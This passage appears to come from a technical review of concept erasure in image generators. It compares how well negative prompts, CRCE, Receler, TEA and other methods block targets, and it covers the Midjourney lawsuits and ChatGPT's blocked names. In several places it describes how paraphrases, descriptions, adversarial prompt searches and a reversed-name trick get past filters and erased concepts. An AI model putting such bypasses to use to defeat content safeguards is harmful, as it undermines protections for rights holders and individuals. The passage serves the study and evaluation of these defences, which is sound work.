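The formula explains why a negative prompt has so little effect on its own. If the user types "Mario" and the negative prompt is also "Mario", the bracket is zero and the sampler uses $\epsilon(x_t,n)$, the ordinary estimate for "Mario". Once the rewriter has replaced the name, the two estimates differ, and the subtraction pushes the sample away from Mario.

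Using "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt had no effect, presumably because few captions describe pictures that way. Ten descriptive keywords, without the character's name, worked as well as the name. So descriptive words can help both to produce a character and to suppress it, but someone still has to choose the right words for each character.

The main weakness of the result is that a product has to know a prompt leads to Mario before it can put Mario in the negative prompt. He and colleagues assumed this knowledge in their main experiment. They sketch two ways to get it, and a language model would probably recognise most famous characters from a description. But the product would then depend mostly on the recogniser to catch every prompt that leads to Mario, and the image model could still draw him.

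The fall to 5 was also measured on prompts that began as names. When users' prompts were paragraph-length descriptions, adding the name to the negative prompt cut the number of characters generated by a little over half.

The results also varied between models. With rewriting and the fullest negative prompt, the number of characters fell from 33 to 1.7 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 28 to 11 for the video model VideoFusion. The lowest counts may be slight underestimates, because GPT-4V's judgements were 82.5% accurate and it probably missed some characters. If most of its errors had been false alarms, it would have reported far more than two characters in 50 pictures.

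### Choosing the most ordinary picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, suggest a rule that doesn't mention any character. The product generates several pictures, measures how different each one is from the others, and shows the user the most typical:

$$y_{\text{generic}} = \arg\min_{y_i} \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

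Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures as measured by an image encoder such as CLIP. Most drawings of "a mustachioed character" have little in common with Mario, so a picture of Mario among them should be an outlier and not be selected.

The rule fails if the model draws Mario too often, as Chiba-Okabe and Su point out, and well under half the time can be too often. Copies of a famous character resemble each other closely, which makes them look typical. Suppose the product makes ten pictures. Two Marios are 0.1 apart, two other characters are 0.5 apart, and a Mario is 0.6 from anyone else (again invented numbers). With two Marios in the batch, each has an average distance of 0.54 and the others have 0.52, so the user sees one of the others. With three Marios, the averages are 0.49 and 0.53, so the user sees Mario.

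The full PREGen method rewrites the prompt, makes several variations of the rewritten text, and adds negative prompts before it picks a picture. Compared with rewriting and negative prompts alone, it more than halved the chance of a copyrighted character appearing when the user typed the character's name, and it almost entirely prevented such characters when the user didn't. The result for indirect prompts is promising, but it depends on the product being able to supply the right negative prompt. The product must also generate a batch of pictures to show one. PREGen's rule for choosing a picture sets no limit on how closely that picture may resemble a protected work, unlike the formal copyright guarantees that some researchers have proposed.

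### The studios' filings against Midjourney

The lawsuits against Midjourney are the best-documented case of a commercial service producing characters that the prompt didn't name. The first complaint, Disney and Universal's *Midjourney Lawsuit* (2025), includes a series of 29 examples from Yoda to Shrek, each with the prompt and a screenshot. The prompt names a character in 24 of them. Four prompts give only the title of a film or series, or the name of a studio, and the single word "Pixar" produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The remaining prompt described a fight between superheroes without naming any, and the picture showed Spider-Man. Warner Bros. Discovery also reports that a generic request for a comic-book battle returned Superman, Batman and Flash.

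Someone could ask for a superhero fight without trying to evade a filter. The prompt doesn't identify Spider-Man, and an invented hero would have satisfied it. These examples are therefore better evidence about ordinary use than a 60-word description of his costume would be. An edit that blocked only the words "Spider-Man" might do little to prevent such outputs.

The studios picked these examples to support their case, though, and a screenshot of one success doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Spider-Man might appear in every such picture or in one of fifty. According to Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Midjourney has asked the court for information that would help settle this: all the prompts the studios entered and all the results, not only those that led to allegedly infringing pictures. The request is part of a wider dispute over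 how much the studios must reveal about their own use of AI, which Moon (2026) also covers in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*.

An outsider can infer little about why a product's output changes, as an episode in the second complaint shows. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney's video generator refused at launch to animate many pictures of the studio's characters. In August 2025 Midjourney removed this restriction and told subscribers to expect "fewer blocked jobs". A user who tried one of these pictures before and after would have seen the service refuse it and then animate it. If the allegation is right, Midjourney had switched off a filter, but in a laboratory test the same change might look like an erasure wearing off.

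The court has since consolidated the cases, and in 2026 the two sides were still arguing over their scope and exchanging evidence. Midjourney maintains that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use. It has also tried to narrow the claims after a Supreme Court ruling in March on internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios oppose this attempt. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan for handing over the training data, which requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used for versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

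That data could show how many pictures of Spider-Man the models learned from and, if it includes the captions, how many were captioned only "superhero". To find out whether ESD or MACE would have stopped Midjourney's model from generating him, someone would have to edit the model with each method and run the same prompts again.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

Blocking a name can also stop requests that have nothing to do with the person. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza to the list.

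This case is unusual because outsiders could tell which part of the product was responsible. The names caused no trouble when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, so Ars Technica concluded that a fixed filter in ChatGPT was blocking the model's output before the user saw it. 404 Media found that the error still occurred when the prompt contained Mayer's name only in reverse and asked ChatGPT to read it backwards, which suggests that the filter was checking the answer, whether or not it also checked the question. The model could produce the names, and nothing indicates that anyone had tried to make it unlearn them.

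The reasons for the list are less clear. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had in fact exposed it. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica infers the other names were listed because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objects that this is speculation, at least for Faber and Zittrain, and that seems fair. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, but OpenAI did not publicly connect that with the block.

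OpenAI explained the block on Mayer's name to *The Guardian*, saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. *The Independent* reported in "ChatGPT is refusing to say five things" that by 3 December ChatGPT could write the name again, but the other five names still caused errors. According to *Entrepreneur*, when asked about David Mayer after the fix, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context.

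An error message is a poor response to a common name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. While ChatGPT blocked the name, it would have failed at the task, although the request had nothing to do with whichever David Mayer the tool had flagged. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know which one that was. The filter also let strangers interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that an image with the name in barely legible letters could stop a session without the user knowing why.

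A filter like this probably also lets through some of what it is meant to stop. Hood complained about a false story, which would harm him just as much if it identified him by his office and town. If the filter checks only for his name, it would let that version through and block a true account of his whistleblowing that names him.

A later complaint concerns false output that stopped without any visible block. ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as a murderer, and the privacy group noyb complained to the data protection authorities. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the chatbot no longer produces the story when someone asks about him. Noyb attributes this to the fact that ChatGPT can now search the web for his name, and suspects that the material behind the story is still in the training data of current models. In an earlier case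 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. If noyb is right about Holmen, the story could return whenever ChatGPT answers without searching.

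## Methods that target more than the name, and their cost to related concepts

Prompts that describe the target in other words can get past filters that check for a name and edits built from one phrase, so newer methods target more than the name. Some have a language model list other phrases for the target. Others search for inputs that bring the target back and train the model against them, or retrain the text encoder until it encodes prompts about the target much like prompts about something harmless. The risk is that the edit also affects related concepts, so that a model that can no longer draw a dog can't draw a wolf either.

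### Longer lists

Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, had ChatGPT write two lists for each target, one with 15 terms that refer to it and one with 15 similar things that should survive. For "horse", the terms to erase include "mare", "stallion" and "steed", and the things to keep include mules, zebras and donkeys. ChatGPT also graded its confidence in each entry, which gives a weight $w$ between 0.2 and 1. CRCE then adds two sums to ESD's loss:

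$$L = L_{\mathrm{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(c') - \epsilon^{-}(c)\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} w_r\left\|\epsilon_\theta(r) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(r)\right\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon^{-}(c)$ is the reversed noise estimate that ESD uses as its training target for the name $c$. The edited model therefore learns to treat "mare" the way ESD treats "horse", and to keep treating "mule" as the original model did. Each training step randomly picks $M = 5$ terms to erase and $N = 3$ to keep.

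A simpler approach is to erase everything whose text vector lies close to the target's. RealEra does roughly this by sampling random points around the name. But in CLIP's space, "cat" is closer to "dog" (a distance of 0.42) than "guide dog" is (0.54), so a sphere around "dog" large enough to include guide dogs also includes cats.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities. They trained on ten entries from each list and held out five. They used a model that interprets images to judge the pictures. The table gives normalised recovery for objects, from the name and from the unseen terms. The last column shows how often each model drew the unseen similar concepts, as a share of the original model's rate.

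| Method | Name | Unseen terms | Similar concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 4% | 44% | 87% |
| UCE | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| Receler | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| MACE | 3% | 10% | 85% |
| CRCE | 2% | 29% | 99% |

CRCE protected similar concepts almost perfectly, but MACE, which received no list of synonyms, let through only about a third as many unseen terms as CRCE did. In their discussion, Xue and colleagues quote 12.8% leakage for CRCE on objects, but that is the rate for terms it was trained on. The rate for unseen terms was 26.3%. The low leakage figures for UCE and Receler mean little, because those models could barely generate similar concepts either.

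The 26.3% probably understates the leakage a little. Xue and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of $M$ and $N$ and chose the one with the lowest leakage on the unseen terms; the other fifteen leaked between 31% and 56%. They attribute the worst results to conflicting signals from long lists, but using one term of each kind did as badly as using ten.

Some of the unseen terms also contain the name. For "horse" they are "domestic horse", "thoroughbred", "Arabian horse", "light riding horse" and "wild horse". The terms for characters and celebrities are much closer to descriptions, such as "the Hunger Games heroine" for Katniss Everdeen. For characters, recovery from unseen terms was 25% after CRCE and 26% after ESD-x, so training on ten extra phrases made almost no difference to phrases outside the list. For celebrities, it was 7% after CRCE and 60% after ESD-x. That is a large improvement,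 though the original model drew the right person from only 18% of these phrases. One of them, "international film sensation" for Tom Cruise, fits many people.

A longer list can also damage concepts that nobody wanted to erase. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, their list included "Gotham City antagonist", and the edited model could no longer draw Batman properly. Stable Diffusion apparently associated Gotham City more with Batman than with his enemies.

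TICoE, the method introduced in *Beyond Text Prompts*, fills in the gaps between listed phrases. GPT-5 expands a name such as "church" into a bank of prompts, and each training step uses a random mixture of their embeddings:

$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

TICoE adds a little random noise to this mixture and trains on generated pictures of the target at several scales, which should help it separate the target from things with a similar shape. The loss is again ESD's.

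Such a mixture can't lie far outside the region enclosed by the listed prompts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a bank with the name "horse" and its two synonyms would never produce the description's embedding $e_2$, which still yielded the full horse feature after the edit. The bank would need to include a description, but the four sample entries for "church" ("gothic church", "church tower" and so on) all contain the word. In the comparison that introduces the method, the target is a gun and the measure of erasure is resistance to an automated attack that searches for prompts. A good score is evidence of robustness, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary description of a gun still produces one.

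### Training against inputs that bring the target back

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) adds a small eraser network after each cross-attention layer. Together the erasers have about 0.4% as many weights as the denoising network. They receive image features after the prompt has influenced them, so they could in principle respond to a car however the prompt describes it.

The erasers train on ESD's objective while a second process tries to undo their work. It looks for extra token vectors $a$ which, added after the name's embedding $c$, make the edited model agree with the original again:

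$$\min_a \left\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, [c;a], t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t)\right\|^2$$

The erasers then train against the result, and the two processes alternate. Another term keeps the erasers' output near zero outside the part of the picture that attends to the name, which is meant to protect the rest of the scene.

Huang and colleagues erased ten object classes and had ChatGPT write 50 paraphrases for each, many of which don't contain the name. One "airplane" paraphrase describes a stealth bomber flying over a desert. Paraphrases recovered the erased class 20% of the time with Receler, compared with 45% with ESD and 48% with UCE. Plain names recovered it 16% to 18% of the time with all three methods, so Receler was nearly as effective against paraphrases as against names. Automobiles were the exception, with 47% recovery from the name and 66% from paraphrases.

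Most of the gain came from the search. A model with erasers alone still drew the target for 34.9% of paraphrases, and adding the search cut this to 20.9%. This is a little surprising because every input the search produces begins with the name. Training against prompts that contain a word evidently also has an effect on some prompts without it.

Results differ widely on how much Receler damages other concepts. In Huang and colleagues' own test, it kept 93% of the original model's ability to draw the other nine classes. Xue and colleagues found that it kept 11% of similar concepts, and in EraseBench it could draw a tiger only 27% of the time after "cat" was erased. Closeness to the target can't explain such a large difference. The nine classes are less closely related to it on average, but the test still includes close pairs such as cats and dogs, or deer and horses. Xue and colleagues describe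 some of Receler's pictures as pure colour, which suggests that their copy, trained with the default settings, was damaged overall.

### Retraining the text encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder, which takes about five seconds, and leaves the denoising network unchanged. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in the target concept, such as one about a topless woman in a garden and one about a woman in a summer dress there. A discriminator network learns to tell the encodings of the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Another loss term keeps the encodings of the harmless prompts close to their original values.

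The reasoning behind this doesn't depend on a name. The image network receives only the encodings, so if nothing can tell the two groups of encodings apart, the image network can't treat them differently either. Farashah and colleagues prove a version of this:

$$R_{\text{target}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

$R$ is the average probability that a group of prompts produces the target. The value of $d$ is twice the difference between the shares of target and harmless prompts flagged by the classifier that best separates their encodings. To use invented numbers again, if the classifier flags 60% of the target prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, $d$ is 0.2. If the harmless prompts produce the target 1% of the time, the target prompts can produce it at most 11% of the time.

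But the bound applies to the average over a group of prompts, and the encoder learned to erase nudity from only 250 pairs written by GPT. A description of nudity unlike any in those pairs could still have an encoding that a classifier would easily identify as nudity.

TEA reduced how often attacks with artificial prompts produced nudity, from an average of 92.6% of attempts to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 42.8% to 7.5% on the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. It also removed more than 99% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in pictures generated from I2P prompts. This result is more relevant here because I2P's prompts come from real users and many contain no explicit word. The other tests cover two painters' styles and up to ten celebrities at a time. Farashah and colleagues did not test whether an object comes back through a synonym or a description.

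When the encoder was trained only on the words that carry the target, such as "nude", one of the attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% when training covered every word. The encoder passes information from "nude" to the words after it, as it did with the puppy in MACE's test.

The cost to related concepts is harder to judge. With ten celebrities erased, a detector recognised other celebrities in 82.6% of pictures, down from 89.8% for the original model. For nudity, the check on harmless content uses ordinary captions from the COCO collection. The TICoE paper points out that most COCO captions have little to do with the erased concept, so a model can do well on them even if it has lost the concepts most closely related to the erased one.

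All of these methods edit diffusion models, and their results provide no evidence about image models that generate a picture token by token.

### Thirteen methods on the same prompts

The developers of these methods used different prompts and had different ideas of what should survive erasure, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, ran thirteen methods on one set of prompts. They erased "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. To create prompts that omit the name, they collected captions that contain it, picked out the words that often appear with it, and built prompts from those words alone. The words for "horse" include "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack", and those for "castle" include "moat" and "drawbridge".

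CLIP assigned each picture one of 65 labels. For each target, Wang and colleagues also chose five to seven neighbouring concepts by comparing activations inside the model. They divided the edited model's rate of drawing each neighbour by the original model's rate. The original model produced the target from 58.7% of the context prompts. The table shows results for eight of the methods, averaged over the five targets.

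| Method | Name no longer works | Target from context prompts | Normalised recovery | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 18% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 42% | 85.1% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 36% | 80.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 15% | 71.5% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 14% | 64.7% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 1% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 5% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 98.5% | 3.5% | 6% | 18.0% |

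SEOT, SAFREE and SLD act while the model is running. SEOT and SAFREE adjust the prompt's embedding, and SLD steers the denoising away from the target. STEREO learns two artificial words that bring the target back, then suppresses everything in the space between them. Wang and colleagues' summary table lists 99.8% for STEREO in the name column, but their five separate results average 98.5%.

The paper's main contrast is between STEREO and SEOT. STEREO nearly eliminates indirect recovery but loses more than four-fifths of the neighbouring concepts, while SEOT keeps most neighbours but still lets through almost half as many targets as before. SLD and RECE both allow less indirect recovery than STEREO and keep about three times as many neighbours, so most of STEREO's damage to neighbours was not necessary to keep indirect recovery low.

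Wang and colleagues report that no method, on average, both stopped the name from working in more than 90% of pictures and preserved more than 80% of related concepts. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, stopping the name from working in 94.2% of pictures and preserving 76.4% of related concepts.

This rule uses the name to measure erasure, although the paper is about prompts that leave it out. UCE looks much better when judged by context prompts, with 18% recovery and 88.6% of neighbours kept. The paper reports that UCE's leakage rates for five targets average 10.5%, with a standard deviation of 23.4 percentage points. That is close to the highest standard deviation possible for five rates with this average, so nearly all of the leakage came from a single target.

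SEOT and AdvUnlearn pass the rule for castles, and ESD passes it for snakes, one of five extra targets that Wang and colleagues tried with four of the methods. However, the context prompts produced a snake in 6.8% of pictures after ESD, compared with 6.0% before, so the edit did not suppress them. SEOT's recovery for castles was 68%. Only AdvUnlearn suppressed the context prompts, with 11% recovery, though that figure rests on a base rate of only 9.5%.

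The base rates behind the average also vary widely. Context prompts made the original model draw a cat 96% of the time but a dog only 27%. SEOT's recovery was 35% for cats and 111% for dogs.

Erasing a concept also damaged its neighbours in FLUX, a newer model with a different design. When Wang and colleagues used ESD to erase "dog", "cat" and "castle" from it, the model kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbours, but at least 95% of unrelated things such as teapots.

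### The overlap theorem

Wang and colleagues argue that no future method can avoid this trade-off, and they offer a proof. They describe each prompt by an activation vector, the average output of one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising. The vectors of all the prompts that draw horses make up the horse region, which they widen slightly in every direction. If $R_u$ is the target's region and the $R_{c'}$ are the regions of other concepts, the overlap coefficient is

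$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c' \ne u} R_{c'}\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

The overlap is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. An edit is $\varepsilon$-robust if the model draws the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt. The measure of preservation is $\gamma$, an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves the activation vectors of prompts for other concepts.

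The proof assumes that activations and pictures change together smoothly. When an activation vector moves by one unit, the probability of drawing the target can change by at most $L$. A prompt that always drew a horse must now do so with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so its vector has to move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Wang and colleagues then say that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts lie in the overlap and have to move just as far. This gives

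$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

For horses, the estimates are $\kappa = 0.81$ and $L = 0.174$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, prompts for other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 units on average. If $\kappa$ is above zero, a method cannot both erase a concept perfectly and preserve the others perfectly.

The weak step is from volume to prompts. $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region's volume, but the bound depends on a share of the prompts for other concepts. The appendix assumes that this share of prompts is at least as large as $\kappa$, an assumption it calls "mass-volume regularity". According to the appendix, this holds when prompts are spread roughly evenly over their regions.

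Spreading the prompts evenly doesn't give that result. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10, of which 8.1 overlaps with other concepts, and those concepts together occupy 1,000. Then $\kappa$ is 0.81, but evenly spread prompts for other concepts land in the overlap only 0.81% of the time, so the lower bound shrinks to a hundredth. Adding teapots and volcanoes to the list of other concepts would shrink the bound further without changing $\kappa$. The gap is smaller if the list contains only close neighbours, but it still depends on how large their regions are compared with the target's.

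The bound also requires only that activations move, and a model can move them a long way and still draw the neighbour. When used to erase "dog", ESD moved the neighbours' activations by an average of 235 units and STEREO moved them by 257, but ESD kept 93.5% of the neighbours and STEREO kept 1.8%.

In Wang and colleagues' closest numerical check, STEREO's displacement is nearly proportional to $\kappa$ across the five targets. Four of these are animals with $\kappa$ between 0.77 and 0.89, so the check mostly compares animals with castles. It also uses $\kappa$ from one layer and displacement from another. At the layer where they measured displacement, $\kappa$ is slightly higher for castles (0.39) than for cats (0.36), but STEREO moved the neighbours of cats three times as far as those of castles. Even at the usual layer, $\kappa$ for castles depends on when it is measured. It is 0.27 halfway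 through denoising but 0.77 after a fifth of the steps, about the same as for cats.

The experiment can't place any method on the theoretical curve either, because $\varepsilon$ is the worst case over all prompts, while the measured leakage is an average over a sample. After erasure with STEREO, the target appeared in 3.5% of pictures, with one picture for each of 100 to 235 prompts per concept. If even one prompt always produced the target, $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the bound would be zero, which any method satisfies.

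A weaker claim survives these objections, which is that when a prompt for another concept shares its activations with prompts that draw the target, robust erasure has to change what the model does with that prompt. But the smoothness assumption has a consequence that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Two prompts with the same activation vector must have the same probability of drawing a horse. A prompt for a neighbouring concept that has exactly the same activation vector as a horse prompt must therefore draw horses too, which is the correct result if the prompt is "a mare".

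### Whether a mare is a horse or a neighbour

Wang and colleagues count mares as neighbours of horses, meaning that a method should preserve mares when it erases horses. The full lists for the five main targets follow.

| Target | Neighbours to preserve | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 0.89 |
| Bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 0.82 |
| Horse | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 0.81 |
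| Cat | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 0.77 |
| Castle | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 0.27 |

Every neighbour of "dog" is a dog. The extra targets are similar. The neighbours of "snake" include cobras and pythons, and those of "tree" include oaks and pines. By ordinary usage, at least 44 of the 63 neighbours across all ten targets are instances of the thing to be erased.

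Other researchers put the same words on the opposite list.

| Word | Target | Should disappear | Should survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitten | cat | Wei and colleagues; Amara and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| puppy | dog | Xue and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| mare, stallion, pony | horse | Xue and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| jeep, SUV | car | Huang and colleagues (jeep) | Wang and colleagues (SUV) |

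SEE also requires everything below the target in the hierarchy to disappear. Wang and colleagues instead scored the loss of sub-breeds as damage, even though they had included "sub-breeds" in the list of phrases they gave SAFREE to suppress.

The preservation score is the edited model's success rate on a neighbour divided by the original model's. Normalised recovery is calculated the same way, so when a neighbour should have been erased along with the target, a high preservation score indicates leakage. After ESD erased "dog", the model scored 93.5% because it could still draw labradors and beagles almost as well as before. With STEREO, the score was 1.8% because the model could barely draw them. ESD also seemed to erase "snake" cleanly, but the model kept 81% of its ability to draw cobras, pythons and other snakes.

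The labels affect the leakage figures too. CLIP had to choose one of 65 labels, which include "mare" and "stallion" for horses and "brown bear" and "grizzly" for bears. If a context prompt produces a horse and CLIP labels it "mare", the picture counts as a successful erasure. Wang and colleagues checked the classifier by testing whether it could tell the five targets apart. It did so very well, but that doesn't show whether it would label a horse "horse" or "mare". After ESD erased "butterfly", the context prompts produced more than twice as many pictures labelled "butterfly" as before. Perhaps the original model had drawn monarchs and swallowtails, which have their own labels, and the edited model drew plainer butterflies.

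The overlap also depends heavily on which neighbours are chosen. Mares alone give horses a $\kappa$ of 0.78, ponies raise it to 0.81, and the other five neighbours add nothing. Without the ponies, mares, stallions and foals, which are all horses, $\kappa$ would be between 0.41, the value for donkeys alone, and 0.81. Horses therefore overlap with animals that aren't horses, but the published figure may be up to twice the $\kappa$ for those animals.

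Wang and colleagues' main evidence that overlap causes damage is that STEREO's preservation falls steadily as $\kappa$ rises, from castles through cats, horses and bears to dogs. But the share of listed neighbours that are true instances of the target rises in the same order, from none for castles to one in five for cats and all five for dogs. A method that erased each target thoroughly would therefore appear to damage the neighbours of dogs more than those of castles, even if it never harmed a concept that was only related to its target. The extra targets partly separate the two explanations, because nearly all their neighbours are true instances while $\kappa$ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. For these targets, STEREO's preservation varies much less, between 16% and 27%, and its link with $\kappa$ is weaker.

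Part of the damage is real under any reading. STEREO kept 14.7% of the seven neighbours of "horse" on average. Even if it had kept no ponies, mares, stallions or foals at all, it could have kept at most 34% of the donkeys, zebras and mules. The same calculation for cats, leaving out kittens, gives at most 35% of the lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs. For castles, whose list has no obvious instances except perhaps the keep, it kept 32%. The list for dogs can't show any wrongful damage, because it contains nothing but dogs. A broader score that also covers foxes, coyotes, jackals and hyenas fell from 79% to 5%, so STEREO probably harmed those as well. (The 5% is hard to square with the 64% of unrelated controls that the same model kept.)

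It is much less clear whether such damage is unavoidable. Xue and colleagues' test includes mares and puppies among the terms to erase, and mules and wolves among those to keep. For objects, MACE's removal rate was 97% for names and 90% for unseen terms, and it kept 85% of similar concepts. Those figures would pass Wang and colleagues' rule, although MACE was not among their thirteen methods. However, the similar concepts are easier to keep in this test, since the unseen ones for "horse" include giraffes and hippopotamuses. Xue and colleagues also noticed that some of MACE's scenes turned into texture.

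The dispute doesn't apply to celebrities, who have no subtypes. In the same test, MACE kept only 33% of the other celebrities, while CRCE kept 93% and cut recovery from names to 2%. CRCE's low recovery from descriptions is weaker evidence, because the original model rarely drew the right person from a description.

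## What a concept-level guarantee would have to state

Unlike the leakage rates reported so far, a guarantee would also cover prompts that nobody has tried yet, which is presumably what a film studio or a regulator wants when a company says it has erased something. The guarantee has to state which inputs it covers, who decides whether an output shows the target, and what observation would prove it false. The table lists five candidate guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest.

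| Guarantee | What it covers | Who decides what counts as the concept | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed strings | Prompts that contain a phrase on a list | Whoever writes the list | One picture of the target from a listed phrase |
| Embeddings near the name | Text vectors within a set distance of some starting prompts | Whoever picks those prompts and trains the detector | Average leakage above the limit within that distance |
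| Average over indirect prompts | Prompts from a stated source, such as descriptions by members of the public | The people who write the prompts and judge the pictures | A fresh sample from the same source that leaks clearly more |
| Every prompt | Anything a user can type | A judge who never makes mistakes | A single prompt that produces the target more often than the limit |
| Relative to a model never trained on the concept | Anything a user can type | Whoever chooses the training data to leave out | A prompt that produces the target much more often than it does in the other model |

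The relative promise is in one way weaker than the promise about every prompt, because it allows the edited model to produce the target as often as the other model does. It comes last because fully keeping it would require the model to lose everything it learned about the target in training.

A blacklist can meet the guarantee about listed strings exactly, because the program never passes those prompts to the model. Edits to the model don't meet even that guarantee, since with every method in EMMA, the object was still detected in some pictures generated from its name.

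A promise about an average needs a random sample of prompts. Suppose 3,000 people each write one description of a dog, an edited model draws one picture from each, and dogs appear in 2% of the pictures. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average $\hat\mu$ of $n$ independent trials, each scored between 0 and 1, is likely to fall below the true average $\mu$:

$$\Pr(\mu - \hat\mu \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

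With $n = 3{,}000$, a shortfall of 2.8 percentage points has a probability below 1%. The company could therefore say with 99% confidence that such descriptions produce a dog less than 4.8% of the time on average, provided the pictures were all judged correctly. That would be a useful promise if the unedited model usually drew a dog from the same descriptions. But the promise could hold even if one description in fifty produced a dog every time, and users can share those descriptions.

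### A certificate for embeddings near a prompt

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, September 2026) offers a guarantee about embeddings, meant to put an upper limit on leakage because ordinary testing gave no stable figure. The tests used three copies of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, each edited to erase sexual content using ESD, UCE or a third method. Automated searches looked for prompts that still produced sexual content. With a budget of 100 queries, the searches never succeeded. With 10,000, the average success rate was 8% for ESD, 65% for UCE and 60% for the third method, and the rates had not levelled off. A low success rate in a short search is therefore weak evidence about what a longer search would find.

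The certificate replaces the search with random sampling around known prompts. If $x_c$ is the embedding of a prompt about the target, its neighbourhood is

$$S_r(c) = \{x_c + U_c\,\alpha : \|\alpha\| \le r\}$$

where the columns of $U_c$ are directions in which the embedding becomes more or less typical of the target, and $r$ limits how far it can move. In the experiments there is only one such direction. It comes from a simple classifier (logistic regression) that learned to tell prompts about the target from unrelated captions. Each neighbourhood is thus a short line through one prompt, in a space that for the newer SDXL-Turbo has 2,048 dimensions.

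In each trial, the procedure moves a prompt's embedding a random distance along the line. One classifier checks whether the moved embedding still expresses the target. If it doesn't, the trial counts as a steering failure. Otherwise, the edited model generates an image from the embedding, and another classifier checks the image for the target.

Mansi and colleagues then add up everything that could make the true leakage $p^*$ higher than the measured rate:

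$$p^* \le \hat p_{\text{steer}} + \hat p_{\text{image}} + \hat e_1 + \hat e_2 + \text{margins}$$

The first term is the share of steering failures, conservatively counted as leaks. The second is the share of pictures in which the classifier found the target. $\hat e_1$ and $\hat e_2$ are the two classifiers' error rates, and the margins come from applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the four estimates. At 99% overall confidence, margins of 0.5 percentage points for the text measurements and 1.5 for the image measurements require 138,156 text trials and 12,270 pictures.

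The worked example is violence in SDXL-Turbo before any edit. Steering failed in 26.8% of trials, the classifier found violence in 15.8% of pictures, and the two error rates were 13.4% and 13.7%. Adding these figures and 4 points for the margins gives a total of 73.7%.

Mansi and colleagues call this limit loose, as expected before any unlearning. But only 15.8 of the 73.7 points measure what the model drew, so if an edit removed violence perfectly and the other terms stayed the same, the certificate would still allow 57.9% leakage. The 15.8% is also surprisingly low for an unedited model, probably because the sampling picks distances near the point where the text classifier stops detecting the target, so many of the embeddings may be only faintly violent.

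Formally, $p^*$ is an average over randomly chosen points in the neighbourhood, so one point could produce the erased concept every time without violating the bound. The paper nevertheless describes the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood.

### Testing the certificate

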